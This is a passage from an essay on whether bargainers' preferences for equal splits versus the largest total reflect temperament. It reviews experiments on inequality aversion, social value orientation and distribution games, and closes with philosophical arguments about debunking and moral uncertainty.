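If pairs instead follow Nash's rule, two selfish people would choose (40,70) over (50,50), because 40 × 70 = 2,800 and 50 × 50 = 2,500. Yet 71% of pairs offered this choice signed the equal contract. If each of those pairs included someone averse to inequality, the same calculation with 0.71 implies that at least 46% of people are averse to it.

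The aversion could be very mild. If α and β are both 0.1, the utilities of (40,70) are 37 and 67. Their product is 2,479, which is just low enough for two people with this degree of aversion to choose equality.

The two percentages come from rival theories, so adding them and calling the remaining 25% selfish would be a mistake. The 46% also relies on Nash's rule, and if preferences depend only on the contract itself, the compromise effect contradicts that rule.

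The 29% figure has a different weakness, which is that it relies on counting every unequal agreement as evidence of concern for others. On the menu with 240, pairs settled 29% of the rounds by rock-paper-scissors. Two selfish people would play for an even chance of 40 or 240, since that is worth 140 on average. Without those rounds, only about 22% of pairs signed an unequal contract, and the lower bound drops to roughly 12%.

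### What ultimatum games leave out

The best-known experiments on fairness can't show whether bargainers prefer equal shares or the largest total. In an ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a fixed sum, say £100, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Because every accepted split has the same total, an offer of £50 could come from a proposer who cares about equality or from one who cares about the total.

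A responder who rejects £20 gives up the total, but she might do so because she values equality or because she is irritated with the person who would get £80. If she accepts, she may care about the total or just want the £20. She never has to choose between an equal agreement and an unequal one with a larger total.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, try to separate the motives behind rejection with a model that adds a moral one. People choose an offer and a smallest acceptable offer before they know which role they will have. Their utility is

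$$u_i=(1-\kappa)\,\pi(x_i,x_j)-\alpha\max[\pi(x_j,x_i)-\pi(x_i,x_j),0]+\kappa\,\pi(x_i,x_i),$$

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the two people's strategies and π(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) is what the first earns against the second. The last term is what a person would earn if the other did exactly as she does, and κ is the weight she gives to that question. The model leaves out any discomfort at being ahead, because an earlier experiment found none on average.

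With £100 at stake and each pound mattering equally, a responder with moderate values of α and κ refuses anything below

$$\frac{100\,\alpha}{1-\kappa+2\alpha}.$$

If α is zero, she accepts every offer, however moral she is, unless she ignores her actual payoff altogether. If α is 0.5, she refuses anything below £25 when κ is zero and below about £29 when κ is 0.3. A moral person gives less weight to the money she loses by refusing, so the same resentment leads her to refuse more offers. The paper calls α spite, because someone who is behind and dislikes the gap effectively puts a negative weight on the other person's payoff. Fehr and Schmidt treat the same parameter as a dislike of inequality, and we cannot tell from rejections alone which name is right.

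When two people simultaneously demand shares of a dollar, moral concern can produce an equal split without any spite. In *Moral Preferences in Bargaining*, Juan-Bartroli and Karagözoğlu (2024) show that the equal split is the only equilibrium if both people care enough about what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Their formulas put the threshold at about 0.38 for κ, the weight each person gives this concern. Below the threshold, a very unequal split can be stable even when a slightly unequal one is not. With a κ of 0.2, a 70–30 split can be an equilibrium but a 55–45 split cannot, because the person demanding 55 gains too little to outweigh the moral concern.

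Both models assume a fixed sum. With the three contracts, the same moral question doesn't favor equality. If both people insist on taking the 120, or each insists that the other take it, they get nothing. If both insist on (50,50), each gets 50. If both propose playing rock-paper-scissors for the 120, each gets 80 on average.

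## Whether people differ by temperament

A bargainer who keeps agreeing to (50,50) may favor equality by nature, and one who keeps pressing for (40,120) may favor the largest total, but habit or a guess about what the other side will accept could produce the same behavior. Roth and Schoumaker used only 15 rounds against a computer program to lead people with no known difference in character to different agreements.

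To put the choice down to temperament, we would need evidence of four things:

- The preference lasts, so that the same person makes the same kind of choice months later.
- It shows across tasks, for example when she signs a contract and when she divides money between strangers.
- It survives a change of role. Someone who favors the largest total only when she gets the 120 has a preference for 120.
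- It isn't disguised self-interest, as it would be if she made equal offers only because she feared a refusal.

### How psychologists measure concern for others

Social value orientation is a measure of how much weight a person gives to others' payoffs relative to her own. The most widely used test of it, the triple-dominance measure, asks people to imagine dividing points with a stranger. Van Lange, Schippers and Balliet (2010), in *Who volunteers in psychology experiments?*, give this item as an example:

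| Option | Points for self | Points for the other | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 480 | 80 | 560 | 400 |
| Individualistic | 540 | 280 | 820 | 260 |
| Prosocial | 480 | 480 | 960 | 0 |

The full test has nine such items, and a person who picks the same kind of option at least six times gets that label. Usually 50–60% of people come out as prosocial, 30–40% as individualists and 8–15% as competitors.

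The prosocial option has both the largest total and the smallest gap between the two payoffs, so people who care only about equality and people who care only about the total both choose it. For example, both would choose (90,90) over (40,120).

The labels capture something about people. According to Van Lange and colleagues, friends and roommates described prosocials as more moralistic and fastidious than others, and prosocials are more likely to give to organizations that help the poor or the ill. Among 62 psychology students, 93% of the prosocials left their contact details to volunteer for experiments, against 67% of the rest. In a larger group who learned that the work paid €7 an hour, the figures were 41% for prosocials, 37% for individualists and 12.5% for competitors, and the gap between prosocials and individualists could easily be chance. But even a perfectly stable score on this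 test would only show a lasting concern for other people, without showing whether that concern was for equality or for the total.

Another measure, the ring test, has a stranger defect. It uses 24 points evenly spaced around a circle, each representing a payoff to the person being tested (on the horizontal axis) and a payoff to someone else (on the vertical axis). The person chooses between each pair of neighbouring points, and the researcher adds up the choices to get an arrow. The arrow's direction measures the person's orientation, and its length measures their consistency.

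A person who always picks the larger total gets a full-length arrow at 45 degrees, which counts as cooperative. If she instead always picks the more equal point, she moves towards (10.6,10.6), where both people gain, on half of the circle, and towards (−10.6,−10.6), where both lose, on the other half. These choices cancel out and leave an arrow of zero length, so a perfect egalitarian looks like someone who answered at random.

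The newer slider measure distinguishes a preference for equality from a preference for the largest total. Six items measure general concern for others, and nine more place prosocial people on a scale from 0, for equality, to 1, for the largest total. Zhang, Deng and Zhu (2017), in *How do individuals evaluate and respond to pro-equality decision makers?*, gave it to 158 Chinese undergraduates. The 119 prosocial students averaged 0.38, with a standard deviation of 0.29. If the scores followed a bell curve, about a third of these students leaned towards the total. People who look alike on the older test therefore differ a good deal in how they weigh equality against the total.

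### Equality at a cost to both people

Van Lange proposed in 1999 that prosocials pursue both equality and the largest total. Eek and Gärling (2006) made these goals conflict in three studies with 157 undergraduates in all. As Zhang and colleagues describe the method, people chose between 500 points each and an alternative such as 600 for themselves and 500 for the other person. Prosocials tended to prefer the equal split, even when the unequal alternative would have given both people more.

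Eek and Gärling also used a modified prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect. Prosocials made the same choice that they believed or knew the other player was making. Someone who always wanted the largest total would have less reason to match the other player.

These students accepted fewer points for both people to keep the split equal, which bargainers for real money almost never do. When Galeotti and colleagues had pairs choose between (50,50) and (60,240), 55 of 56 pairs signed the unequal contract. If even one person in ten had been determined to hold out for equality, about a fifth of the pairs would have included such a person.

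Part of the explanation may be that people lose nothing real when they give up imaginary points. The questionnaire also lets one person decide alone, and the extra 100 points in (600,500) would go to her. She may take 500 to avoid looking greedy rather than because she believes both people are better off with less. In the bargain, the person who would get less also has to sign, so the other can't take more without her consent. And an egalitarian who would get the 60 has to persuade the other person to give up 190 points, while she gives up 10. She may dislike the unequal contract and still decide that the argument isn't worth having.

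Slider scores do predict paid choices to some extent. Zhang and colleagues paid students $2 to $5 depending on their choices, such as one between 370 points each and 520 for themselves with 300 for the other person. When the equal split had the smaller total, students who had scored closer to the total end of the slider chose it less often. But in this example the option with the larger total also gave the chooser 150 more points, so a selfish student would have taken it too.

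Students saw a partner's choices before making their own. Whether the partner had chosen equality also explained about 16% of the variation left over by the other factors in the first study, and about 10% in the second. In the second study, about 5% was explained by whether equality lowered the total.

### Choosing for three people

We can learn more about individuals by removing the negotiation. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, had students in Berlin choose among three ways to pay a group of three. In one version the payoffs, in German marks worth about 50 cents each, were as follows:

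| Allocation | Person 1 | Person who decides | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 4 | 5 | 23 |
| B | 11 | 4 | 6 | 21 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 7 | 19 |

The person who decides gets 4 under every allocation, so she has no selfish reason to prefer one. She is also always the worst off, so wanting to help the worst-off person gives her no reason either. Allocation A has the largest total and C is the most equal. Of 30 students, 60% chose A and 33% chose C.

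Fehr, Naef and Schmidt pointed out in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* (2005) that all of these students studied economics or business. When the researchers gave other groups the same choice, they got very different results.

| Group | Number of people | Chose A (largest total) | Chose C (most equal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and business students, Berlin | 30 | 60% | 33% |
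| Economics and business students, Munich | 109 | 58% | 28% |
| Economics and business students, Zurich | 58 | 53% | 31% |
| Other students, Munich | 83 | 25% | 54% |
| Other students, Zurich | 36 | 22% | 56% |
| Law and medical students and bank employees, Zurich | 162 | 33% | 52% |

Across this game and a similar one, economists were about 25 percentage points less likely than others to choose C, and women were about 10 points more likely than men to choose it. Fehr and Schmidt's earlier paper, *The Role of Equality, Efficiency, and Rawlsian Motives in Social Preferences*, reports that academics from various disciplines and senior citizens also valued equality much more than the total.

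Fehr and colleagues also conclude that political attitudes make no difference, which is stronger than their data allow. Moving six steps to the right on their 11-point political scale lowered the estimated chance of choosing C by about 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. Their regressions also predict individual choices poorly, so knowing that someone is a female economist doesn't tell us much about what she will choose.

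Compared with A, C takes 6 marks from person 1 and gives 2 to person 3. Someone might choose it because they care about equality, or just because they want the richest person to have less.

Engelmann and Strobel offered the same transfer in another game, but there the decider got 12. The transfer cut person 1's amount from 11 to 5 and raised person 3's from 2 to 4. In this game only 27% chose the largest total, and 53% made the transfer. The decider had gone from poorest to richest, but person 3 had also become the poorest of the three. Many students seem to have wanted to help whoever had least, so they looked like egalitarians in one game and utilitarians in the other. Since different students played the two games, we can't tell how many would have switched.

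In Engelmann and Strobel's analysis of all their games, an extra mark for the worst-off person multiplied the odds of choosing an allocation by about 1.5, and an extra mark in the total multiplied them by about 1.2. Inequality as Fehr and Schmidt measure it had no clear additional effect. Fehr and colleagues object that this result depends on which overlapping variables the analysis leaves out, and that it describes an average person who may not exist. The second objection fits the first game, in which a third of the Berlin students chose C.

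Self-interest can't explain all of these choices. In a further game, students could keep 9 marks and leave the other two people with 10 and 1, or keep 7 and leave them with 16 and 5. Of 30 students, 77% took the 7. They gave up about a dollar of their own money so that two strangers could have ten marks more between them. (The choice raised both the total and the payoff of the poorest person, so it doesn't tell us which of these they cared about.)

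A good way to sort people is to vary the price of giving. Suppose a woman has $10 to share with a stranger. If it costs her 50 cents to give him a dollar, she needs to spend $3.33 to leave them with equal amounts, and if it costs her $2, she needs to spend $6.67. Someone who wants equality therefore spends more when giving costs more. Someone who wants the largest total gives everything away at 50 cents and nothing at $2.

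Fisman, Kariv and Markovits used this method in *Individual Preferences for Giving* (2007) and had each person make many such choices. In a later experiment, *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite* (2015), Fisman and colleagues found that Yale law students put more weight on the total than a broad sample of Americans did. The law students who favored equality were also more likely to take jobs at nonprofits. This is some of the best evidence for temperament, because choosing a job is a different kind of decision from those in the experiment and has much larger stakes.

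### Why economists choose differently

The gap between economists and others might come from what economics courses teach or from who signs up for them. Engelmann and Strobel's students were in the first weeks of an introductory course, so they hadn't had time to absorb much. Van Lange and colleagues compared 158 psychology students with 150 economics students, also at an introductory level. On the triple-dominance measure, 57% of the psychology students were prosocial, compared with 36% of the economics students.

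In *Why are Economists so Different?*, Haucap and Müller (2014) studied 577 economics and law students in a game about trusting a stranger with money. The economics students were less trusting and less trustworthy, mostly because the women among them differed from the women studying law. This gap between the women was already present in their first term and widened later. This suggests that both selection and training affect trust, but an economist who distrusts strangers may not care any more about getting the largest total.

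The economists look less generous on one test and keener on the largest total on another. Perhaps many of them did not care much about either equality or the total. Their own payoff was the same under all three allocations, so a selfish student could pick any of them, and Engelmann and Strobel's decision sheet listed the total for each. A student who had no strong feelings but knew that economists approve of large totals would probably choose A. That would be a weak preference, and the student might abandon it if choosing A meant a smaller payoff.

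### Who makes fair offers and who refuses low ones

Carpenter (2003), in *Is fairness used instrumentally?*, tested whether people's orientation predicts how they bargain. He gave 120 students the ring test and classified 59% as egoists, 26% as cooperators, 12% as competitors and 2% as altruists. The students then bargained for real money over ten periods. In five periods, a refusal left both players with nothing. In the other five, the first refusal only shrank the sum, and the player who had refused then made a final offer.

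Offers averaged about 45% of the money. Cooperators offered about 5 percentage points more than competitors, and altruists offered 13 points more, though there were only three altruists. A student's type and the consistency of her answers together explained just 4% of the variation in offers. Offers differed by about 1 point between first and second players. Each student kept the same role throughout, so Carpenter did not test whether the same person behaves differently when she changes sides.

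The egoists' offers depended on whom they expected to meet. An egoist who thought few others were like her offered about 8 points more than a competitor, while one who thought everyone was like her offered about the same as a competitor. Cooperators and altruists made fair offers whatever they expected. So two people can both offer nearly half, one because she thinks it right and the other because she fears a refusal, and an observer can't tell them apart until the second stops fearing a refusal and offers less.

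Carpenter found that competitors, rather than people who believe in fairness, were the most likely to refuse. His estimates imply that a typical competitor offered 35% of the money refuses 48% of the time, an egoist 15% and a cooperator 7%. He concludes that competitors are responsible for most rejections, but they made 18–38% of them, depending on the version of the game, while the more numerous egoists made 38–72%. Competitors did make about twice as many rejections as their share of the players would suggest.

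A bargainer's character is hard to infer from a refusal. Someone who turns down 40 for herself and 120 for the other person, and demands 50 each, may value equality or may hate to see someone else ahead. We would learn more by offering her the 120 and the other person the 40, because an egalitarian would still prefer the equal split, while a competitor would accept the offer.

### What brain scans add

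If people differ by temperament, their brains might respond differently to inequality. For *The Right and the Good*, Hsu, Anen and Quartz (2008) scanned 26 adults while they decided which children in a Ugandan orphanage would lose donated meals. The decisions determined real donations. For example, participants might take 23 meals from one child or 13 from each of two others. The second option spreads the loss more evenly but costs the children three more meals in total.

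*Justice in the brain*, the University of Illinois' announcement of the results, quotes Hsu as saying that people "overwhelmingly" chose equality. Yet only 46% did so when the choice was between losing 23 meals and losing 13 plus 13, and 38% when the alternative to losing 23 was losing 21 plus 5. The overall proportion was probably higher, because equality often meant a smaller extra loss. The children lost three extra meals under equality in six of the 18 decisions, one in another six, and none in the remaining six, so a third of the decisions involved no conflict between equality and the total.

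Brain activity in the insula varied with inequality, activity in the putamen with the total number of meals, and activity in the caudate with a combination of both. People's aversion to inequality correlated with their responses in the insula and caudate at −0.36 to −0.42, which corresponds to 13–18% of the variation in their rankings. This is weak evidence, because only 24 people had usable scans. The paper's p-values are also labelled two-tailed but match one-tailed tests, and when they are doubled, one of the three correlations is no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

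In Caltech's announcement, Quartz suggested that "our basic impulse to be fair isn't a complicated thing that we learn". The scans can't establish that, because every learned skill leaves some trace in the brain, and the participants, who were between 29 and 55 years old, had had decades to learn to be fair.

The insula isn't simply a fairness detector, either. Hsu and colleagues found more activity there when people chose the more equal option. Güroğlu, Will and Crone (2014), in *Neural Correlates of Advantageous and Disadvantageous Inequity in Sharing Decisions*, found activity in the front part of the insula when people chose an unequal split, whoever benefited from it. (Hsu and colleagues' activity was further back, which may account for the difference.)

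### How much the setting changes the choice

Most of these experiments observed people on a single day. Engelmann and Strobel collected one decision from each student, and Carpenter's students finished the ring test within half an hour. Their answers were 85–92% consistent, but a bad mood could also keep someone's answers consistent for half an hour. The Zurich economists chose A, B and C in the same numbers in both of Fehr and colleagues' games. Each economist may have made the same choice twice, or the match may be a coincidence.

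A small change of setting can matter as much as the difference between economists and other people. When Fehr and colleagues had some economics students play an ultimatum game first, the share who chose the largest total was 15 percentage points lower in one later distribution game and 25 points lower in another. They suspect that the ultimatum game led students to see each other as opponents, but they want the result confirmed with other games. If it is, playing one game first can remove much of what looked like a difference in character between economists and other people.

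People can also act against the type a test assigns them. Van den Bergh, Dewitte and de Cremer (2006), in *Are prosocials unique in their egalitarianism?*, found that individualists, who supposedly care only about their own payoff, gave up personal gains when the outcomes were unequal. The researchers suggest that a norm of fairness can override a person's orientation.

The strongest evidence that the setting matters comes from the judgments of outsiders, who have nothing to gain from either answer. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, asked people for the morally best way to divide a fixed amount between two parties. When one party had a stronger position because it could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer or trade with someone else, people overwhelmingly favored giving that party more. Standard bargaining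 models predicted their judgments precisely. When the money was a donation, people instead favored equality or the weaker party.

The amount was fixed, so these judgments were about power and need rather than the largest total. They still show how easily we could misread someone's temperament. If we asked a woman about a sale on Monday and a donation on Tuesday, she might seem indifferent to equality on the first day and devoted to it on the second, even if her views hadn't changed.

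Culture may explain some of the remaining differences, but comparisons are difficult. Hsu and colleagues cite surveys in which Europeans worried more than Americans about income inequality, although rich Americans worried more than rich Europeans. About 75% of Zhang and colleagues' Chinese students were prosocial, compared with 57% of Van Lange and colleagues' Dutch psychology students. But the two groups took different tests, so the gap may not be cultural.

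Van Lange and colleagues treat orientation as a probability. They compare a person to a slot machine that may come up prosocial, individualistic or competitive with each new partner, and allow that the situation can change the odds. This fits the evidence better than two fixed types. A woman who leans towards equality may still sign (40,120) if her partner was generous last time, and a man who leans towards the total may refuse it after an hour of hard bargaining, so one contract is poor evidence of how either leans. To find out, we would have to watch the same person choose as the party who gets 40, as the party who gets 120 and as the arbitrator, preferably months apart.

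## What a difference of temperament would show about who is right

Suppose careful observation did show one person leaning towards (50,50) all her life and another towards (40,120). They would still disagree about which contract is better, and knowing the source of their views might not help them decide. William James (1907), in *The Present Dilemma in Philosophy*, the opening lecture of *Pragmatism*, described the history of philosophy as largely "a certain clash of human temperaments". He thought temperament biases philosophers more than any of their official premises, and that they keep quiet about it because nobody accepts temperament as a reason. He also thought nobody can claim better judgment in a debate because of their temperament. A difference of temperament could therefore explain why the two people disagree without supporting either view.

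James contrasted "tender-minded" thinkers, who go by principles and tend to be religious and optimistic, with "tough-minded" ones, who go by facts and tend to be sceptical. The dispute about the contracts doesn't fit this division well, because Harsanyi and Gauthier both argue from principles and reach opposite conclusions.

### How much temperament explains among philosophers

Yaden and Anderson (2021), in *The psychology of philosophy*, tested James's idea on 314 professional philosophers, who answered 30 philosophical questions and filled in short questionnaires about themselves. The answers yielded 70 separate views, so a few were likely to correlate with a personality trait by chance. After a strict correction for the number of comparisons, none of the five standard personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) predicted any of the views.

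The result closest to the dispute about the total concerns consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results. Philosophers who took more interest in numbers, for example in the tables and graphs in a newspaper, were more likely to be consequentialists. The correlation was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. If both measures followed bell curves, 57% of the half more interested in numbers would be in the more consequentialist half, compared with 43% of the other half.

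Consequentialism was much less closely related to skill than to interest. Its correlation with the philosophers' ratings of their own arithmetic was only 0.07, as was its correlation with their scores on three trick questions that reward a second look. It is also unclear whether interest leads to consequentialism or the reverse, since someone who becomes a consequentialist may start reading the tables. A consequentialist needn't prefer (40,120), because she may count equality among the good results.

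Yaden and Anderson conclude that James went too far, but their survey could easily have missed a modest effect of personality. With 314 people and such a strict correction, a correlation had to reach about 0.19 to count as significant, and they measured each trait with only two questions. *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions* (2019) combined 25 studies with 2,811 participants and found an average effect of that size. More extraverted people were more inclined to think that we can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything we do. Extraversion explained less than 4% of the variation in their answers, though, and free will is a very different subject from dividing money.

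Feltz and Cokely (2012), in *The Philosophical Personality Argument*, drew a general conclusion from findings of this kind:

1. Philosophers use intuitions, such as their immediate reactions to imaginary cases, as evidence for some of their claims.
2. Some differences in these intuitions go with differences in personality.
3. If both of these things are true, the philosophical claims that a person accepts depend partly on her personality.

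The conclusion is easy to accept because "partly" can mean very little. The third step also overlooks that a philosopher may begin with an intuition and abandon it when she sees what it implies, so her personality could shape her first intuition without shaping her final view. Neither objection undermines Feltz and Cokely's practical recommendation that philosophers who rely on intuitions should study them empirically.

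### Three readings of a lasting disagreement

About 68% of the philosophers Yaden and Anderson surveyed thought that discovering links between temperament and philosophical views could have philosophical value. If temperament does explain part of the disagreement about the contracts, the philosophical value of knowing this depends on whether the question of which contract is better has an answer, and on how precise that answer is.

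Even if a difference of temperament explains a dispute, one side may still be mistaken. Two people may disagree about whether a piano is flat because one was born with a better ear, yet one of them is still right. They can check with a tuning fork, but the arbitrator of a contract has no such test. A woman who favors equality can only reflect that with a different temperament she might have been just as sure of the opposite. That gives her and her opponent equal reason to be less confident, so both should move towards the middle, though not far if temperament explains only 5% of the variation.

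Perhaps equality and the total both matter, but there is no exact rate at which to trade one for the other. This is different from a tie. If (50,50) and (40,120) were equally good, (40,121) would be better than (50,50). Someone who thinks that neither division is better, even with the extra point, must believe that the comparison has no precise answer.

An imprecise answer can still rule out some choices. Suppose reasonable people can give a point lost by the worse-off party the same weight as anywhere from 2 to 10 points gained by the other party. Moving from (70,70) to (40,120) gains about 1.7 points for each point lost, so every reasonable person prefers (70,70). Moving from (50,50) to (40,240) gains 19 points for each point lost, so every reasonable person prefers (40,240). Moving from (50,50) to (40,120) gains 7 points for each point lost, so reasonable people may prefer either. Temperament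 can then decide the choice without anyone being mistaken, though it would be a mistake to insist that the other choice is wrong.

There may also be no fact about which contract is better beyond what people care about. In Yaden and Anderson's survey, 59% of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and 30% leaned the other way. If the 30% are right, the two sides differ in what they want, like a couple who want to live in different cities. Either side can still be inconsistent or wrong about the facts. But neither has to give way just because the other feels differently, any more than someone who hates cruelty has to tolerate it in people who don't mind it.

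Evidence that bargainers differ in temperament does little to show which of these readings is correct, because all of them are compatible with such a difference. If people still disagreed after full information, long reflection and a change of roles, that would be some evidence against there being a single answer that everyone could discover. The experiments on bargaining haven't tested anyone under all three conditions.

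### Whether its origin can discredit a judgment

A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by tracing it to a source that has nothing to do with whether the belief is true. Joshua Greene gave a well-known example in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008). A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people would flip a switch to send it towards one person instead, but most would refuse to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. In brain scans, Greene and his colleagues had found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge. He argued that close physical violence sets off an emotional alarm, whereas the judgment that it is better to save five comes from something more like calculation. He gives the emotional reaction little weight because it shouldn't matter morally whether the killing happens at arm's length.

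A supporter of the largest total could say the same about (50,50). Perhaps our unease at a split of 40 and 120 evolved in small groups, where anyone who accepted the smaller share could expect worse treatment next time, whereas finding the total of 160 takes only arithmetic.

Selim Berker replied to Greene in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the scans add no support to the argument. The argument depends on the claim that physical closeness is morally irrelevant, and we reach that claim by thinking about morality. If the claim is true, we can discount the refusals without scanning anybody, and the argument fails if it is false, whatever the scans show.

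This reply is even stronger for the contracts. Many people who would refuse to push the man might agree that distance in itself doesn't matter. But a defender of equality thinks the gap between 40 and 120 does matter, so treating her sensitivity to it as a malfunction assumes that she is wrong.

Both sides calculate, since an egalitarian who notices that 40 is less than 50 is also doing arithmetic. Adding 40 and 120 to get 160 doesn't show that we should choose the contract with the largest sum, and people's attraction to that idea also has psychological causes. Smillie and colleagues found that people who were more open to experience leaned towards consequentialist answers across 20 hypothetical dilemmas. Yaden and Anderson cite Bartels and Pizarro's finding that psychopathic traits predict some utilitarian judgments. Neither finding shows whether the answers were right, even though openness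 sounds like a good quality in a judge and psychopathy like a bad one.

Greene's argument would favor the total more clearly if careful thinkers tended to favor it too. Byrd (2023), in *Great Minds do not Think Alike*, studied 1,299 philosophers and laypeople. Those who did better on tests of reflection were more willing to harm one person to save others in the trolley problem. But most links between reflection and philosophical views disappeared once Byrd allowed for other factors, such as skill with numbers and a preference for open-minded thinking. The remaining links Byrd reports are with views about God, proper names and science.

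A judgment is easier to debunk when it changes with something that both sides consider irrelevant. Fehr and colleagues' economics students chose the largest total less often after playing an ultimatum game. Egalitarians and utilitarians agree that an earlier game doesn't change which allocation is best, so both have reason to distrust some of those choices. They can also agree to ignore someone who praises the largest total only when he would get the 120.

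Some arguments on each side aren't open to this kind of criticism because they don't rest on a feeling about the contracts. Whatever anyone's temperament, a bargainer known to care only about the total gives others a reason to exaggerate, and two people who take turns with the unequal contracts average 80 each instead of 50.

### Finding the moral part of the dispute

Much of what looks like a clash of values may come from other differences, and two people can check this by changing the example. Suppose two arbitrators disagree about which of the three contracts to impose. She would choose (50,50), and he would choose (40,120). Neither gets any of the money, so self-interest can't explain the disagreement. Now suppose they also agree that the points measure everything that matters to the parties, and that no later bargainer will hear of the result. If she was worried that the second party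 would use the 120 to dominate the first, or that other people would learn to make greedy demands, they may no longer disagree.

If it doesn't, they can make further changes, one at a time.

| Change | What the arbitrators now choose between | If she gives up (50,50), what she had objected to |
|---|---|---|
| The parties meet often and swap roles | 50 each per meeting, or an average of 80 each | One person always getting less |
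| The second party can pay the first | (50,50) or (80,80) | Unequal final payoffs |
| The larger payoff rises to 240 | (50,50) or (40,240) | Inequality that brings too small a gain |

When money can be transferred without loss, both arbitrators can recommend (80,80), but they still disagree about ethics. She thinks (80,80) is better than (40,120), and he thinks the two are equally good. Their recommendations can differ when some of the money is lost in the transfer, which the economist Arthur Okun compared to carrying water in a leaky bucket. If the second party pays 45 out of his 120 and the first receives only 35, both end up with 75. She would recommend the payment, whereas he would keep (40,120), because the payment would reduce the total from 160 to 150.

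With a worse leak, the second party might pay 70 and the first receive only 10. The result is (50,50), the equal contract in the original example. Choosing that contract is therefore like using a bucket that loses six sevenths of what it carries. If the most she would tolerate is losing half, which leaves each party with about 67, she should side with him about the original three contracts.

He can look for his own limit by asking whether he prefers (40,120) to (70,70), as someone who cares only about the total must. If he doesn't, he also gives extra weight to the worse-off party, with a weight between 1.7 and 7. If she keeps (50,50) when the larger payoff is 120 but gives it up when that payoff is 240, her weight is between 7 and 19. The two then agree about any menu on which the gain per point lost is below 1.7 or above 19. Their remaining disagreement is about how heavily to count a loss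 to the person who has less, which temperament might explain.

Among real bargainers that part may be small. Most of Galeotti and colleagues' pairs gave up some of the total to agree on (60,60), while hardly any held out for (40,40). Self-interest explains some of this, but few participants behaved as though only equality or only the total mattered.

### When one person feels both pulls

James thought strong temperaments were unusual. "Most of us have a hankering for the good things on both sides," he wrote, and most people probably want both equality and a large total. Such a person may be sure that both matter, in which case she has to weigh them. Or she may be unsure which theory is correct. She could then follow the theory she thinks more likely, or score each option under both theories and average the scores, weighted by her confidence in each theory. But averaging requires a common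 scale, and she can't work out from either theory how many points of the total matter as much as one point for the worse-off party.

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt explore an alternative in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. She imagines that each theory has a delegate in her head, with bargaining power in proportion to her confidence in the theory, and does what the delegates would agree on under a weighted version of Nash's rule. Let *p*ᵢ be her confidence in theory *i*, *u*ᵢ(*x*) the value of option *x* according to that theory, and *d*ᵢ the value of disagreement. She chooses the option that maximizes

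$$\prod_i \bigl(u_i(x)-d_i\bigr)^{p_i}.$$

As with Nash's original rule, doubling all of one theory's values doesn't affect the choice, so she needs no common scale.

The method is most useful when she faces several decisions at once. Suppose she is equally confident in the egalitarian and utilitarian rules and has to choose between (50,50) and (40,70) in one case, and between (50,50) and (49,1000) in another. If she tossed a coin in each case, she would on average lower the smaller payoffs by a combined 5.5 points and raise the totals by a combined 479.5. The delegates can do better by trading. If she signs the equal contract in the first case and the unequal one in the second, the smaller payoffs fall by only 1 and the totals rise by 949. Nash's rule also selects this pair of contracts when the coin tosses are the disagreement point.

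But it is hard to say what disagreement between two parts of one mind would mean, and the answer can change the decision. Suppose she is 60% confident in the egalitarian rule and 40% confident in the utilitarian one, faces the original three contracts, and may use a lottery. If disagreement counts, for each theory, as getting the worst of the three contracts by that theory's standards, she should give (50,50) a 60% chance. If it means that nobody signs anything and the result is worth zero under both theories, she should sign an unequal contract for certain.

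Averaging has a different problem. A theory she thinks is almost certainly false can still determine her decision if the stakes are high enough according to that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the bargaining method somewhat less prone to this, but they tentatively conclude that averaging is better overall.

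## How disagreement about fairness prevents agreement

A person torn between equality and the largest total can decide alone, but when two bargainers hold different principles, both must agree to the same contract. Suppose Ann and Ben can choose (50,50) or (40,120), with Ann's payoff listed first, and get nothing if they don't agree. Each is either a maximizer, who proposes the contract with the largest total, or an equal-splitter, who proposes (50,50).

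| Ann, who would get the 40 | Ben, who would get the 120 | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | Maximizer | Both propose (40,120) |
| Equal-splitter | Equal-splitter | Both propose (50,50) |
| Equal-splitter | Maximizer | Each proposes the contract that pays them more |
| Maximizer | Equal-splitter | Each proposes the contract that pays them less |

Two maximizers agree on (40,120), although Ann would get 10 points more from (50,50), and two equal-splitters agree on (50,50), although Ben would get 70 points more from (40,120). Pairs with different principles disagree, but some of these disagreements are much easier to end than others. If Ben is the maximizer and Ann the equal-splitter, his principle and his interest both favor (40,120), while hers both favor (50,50), so neither has a reason to give way except the fear of ending up with nothing. If Ann is the maximizer and Ben the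 equal-splitter, each argues for the split that gives them less, so whoever gives way earns more, 10 points more for Ann or 70 for Ben.

### What a costly concession proves

Ann learns very little about Ben from his praise of the largest total when he would get the 120, because a selfish man would say the same. Suppose half the people she deals with are sincere maximizers and half are selfish. Both kinds would argue for (40,120) in Ben's position, so after hearing the argument she should still put the chance that he is sincere at 50%.

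Now suppose the unequal contract would give Ben the smaller share. Sincere maximizers still propose it, but perhaps only one selfish person in ten does, hoping for a favor later. The probability that someone who proposes it is sincere is then 10/11, or about 91%.

The size of the sacrifice matters too. A selfish person might give up 10 points to earn a reputation that brings in 70 next time, so an equal-splitter who turns down 120 gives stronger evidence of sincerity than a maximizer who accepts 40. Ben may really believe in a principle that benefits him, but Ann can't tell that from what he says.

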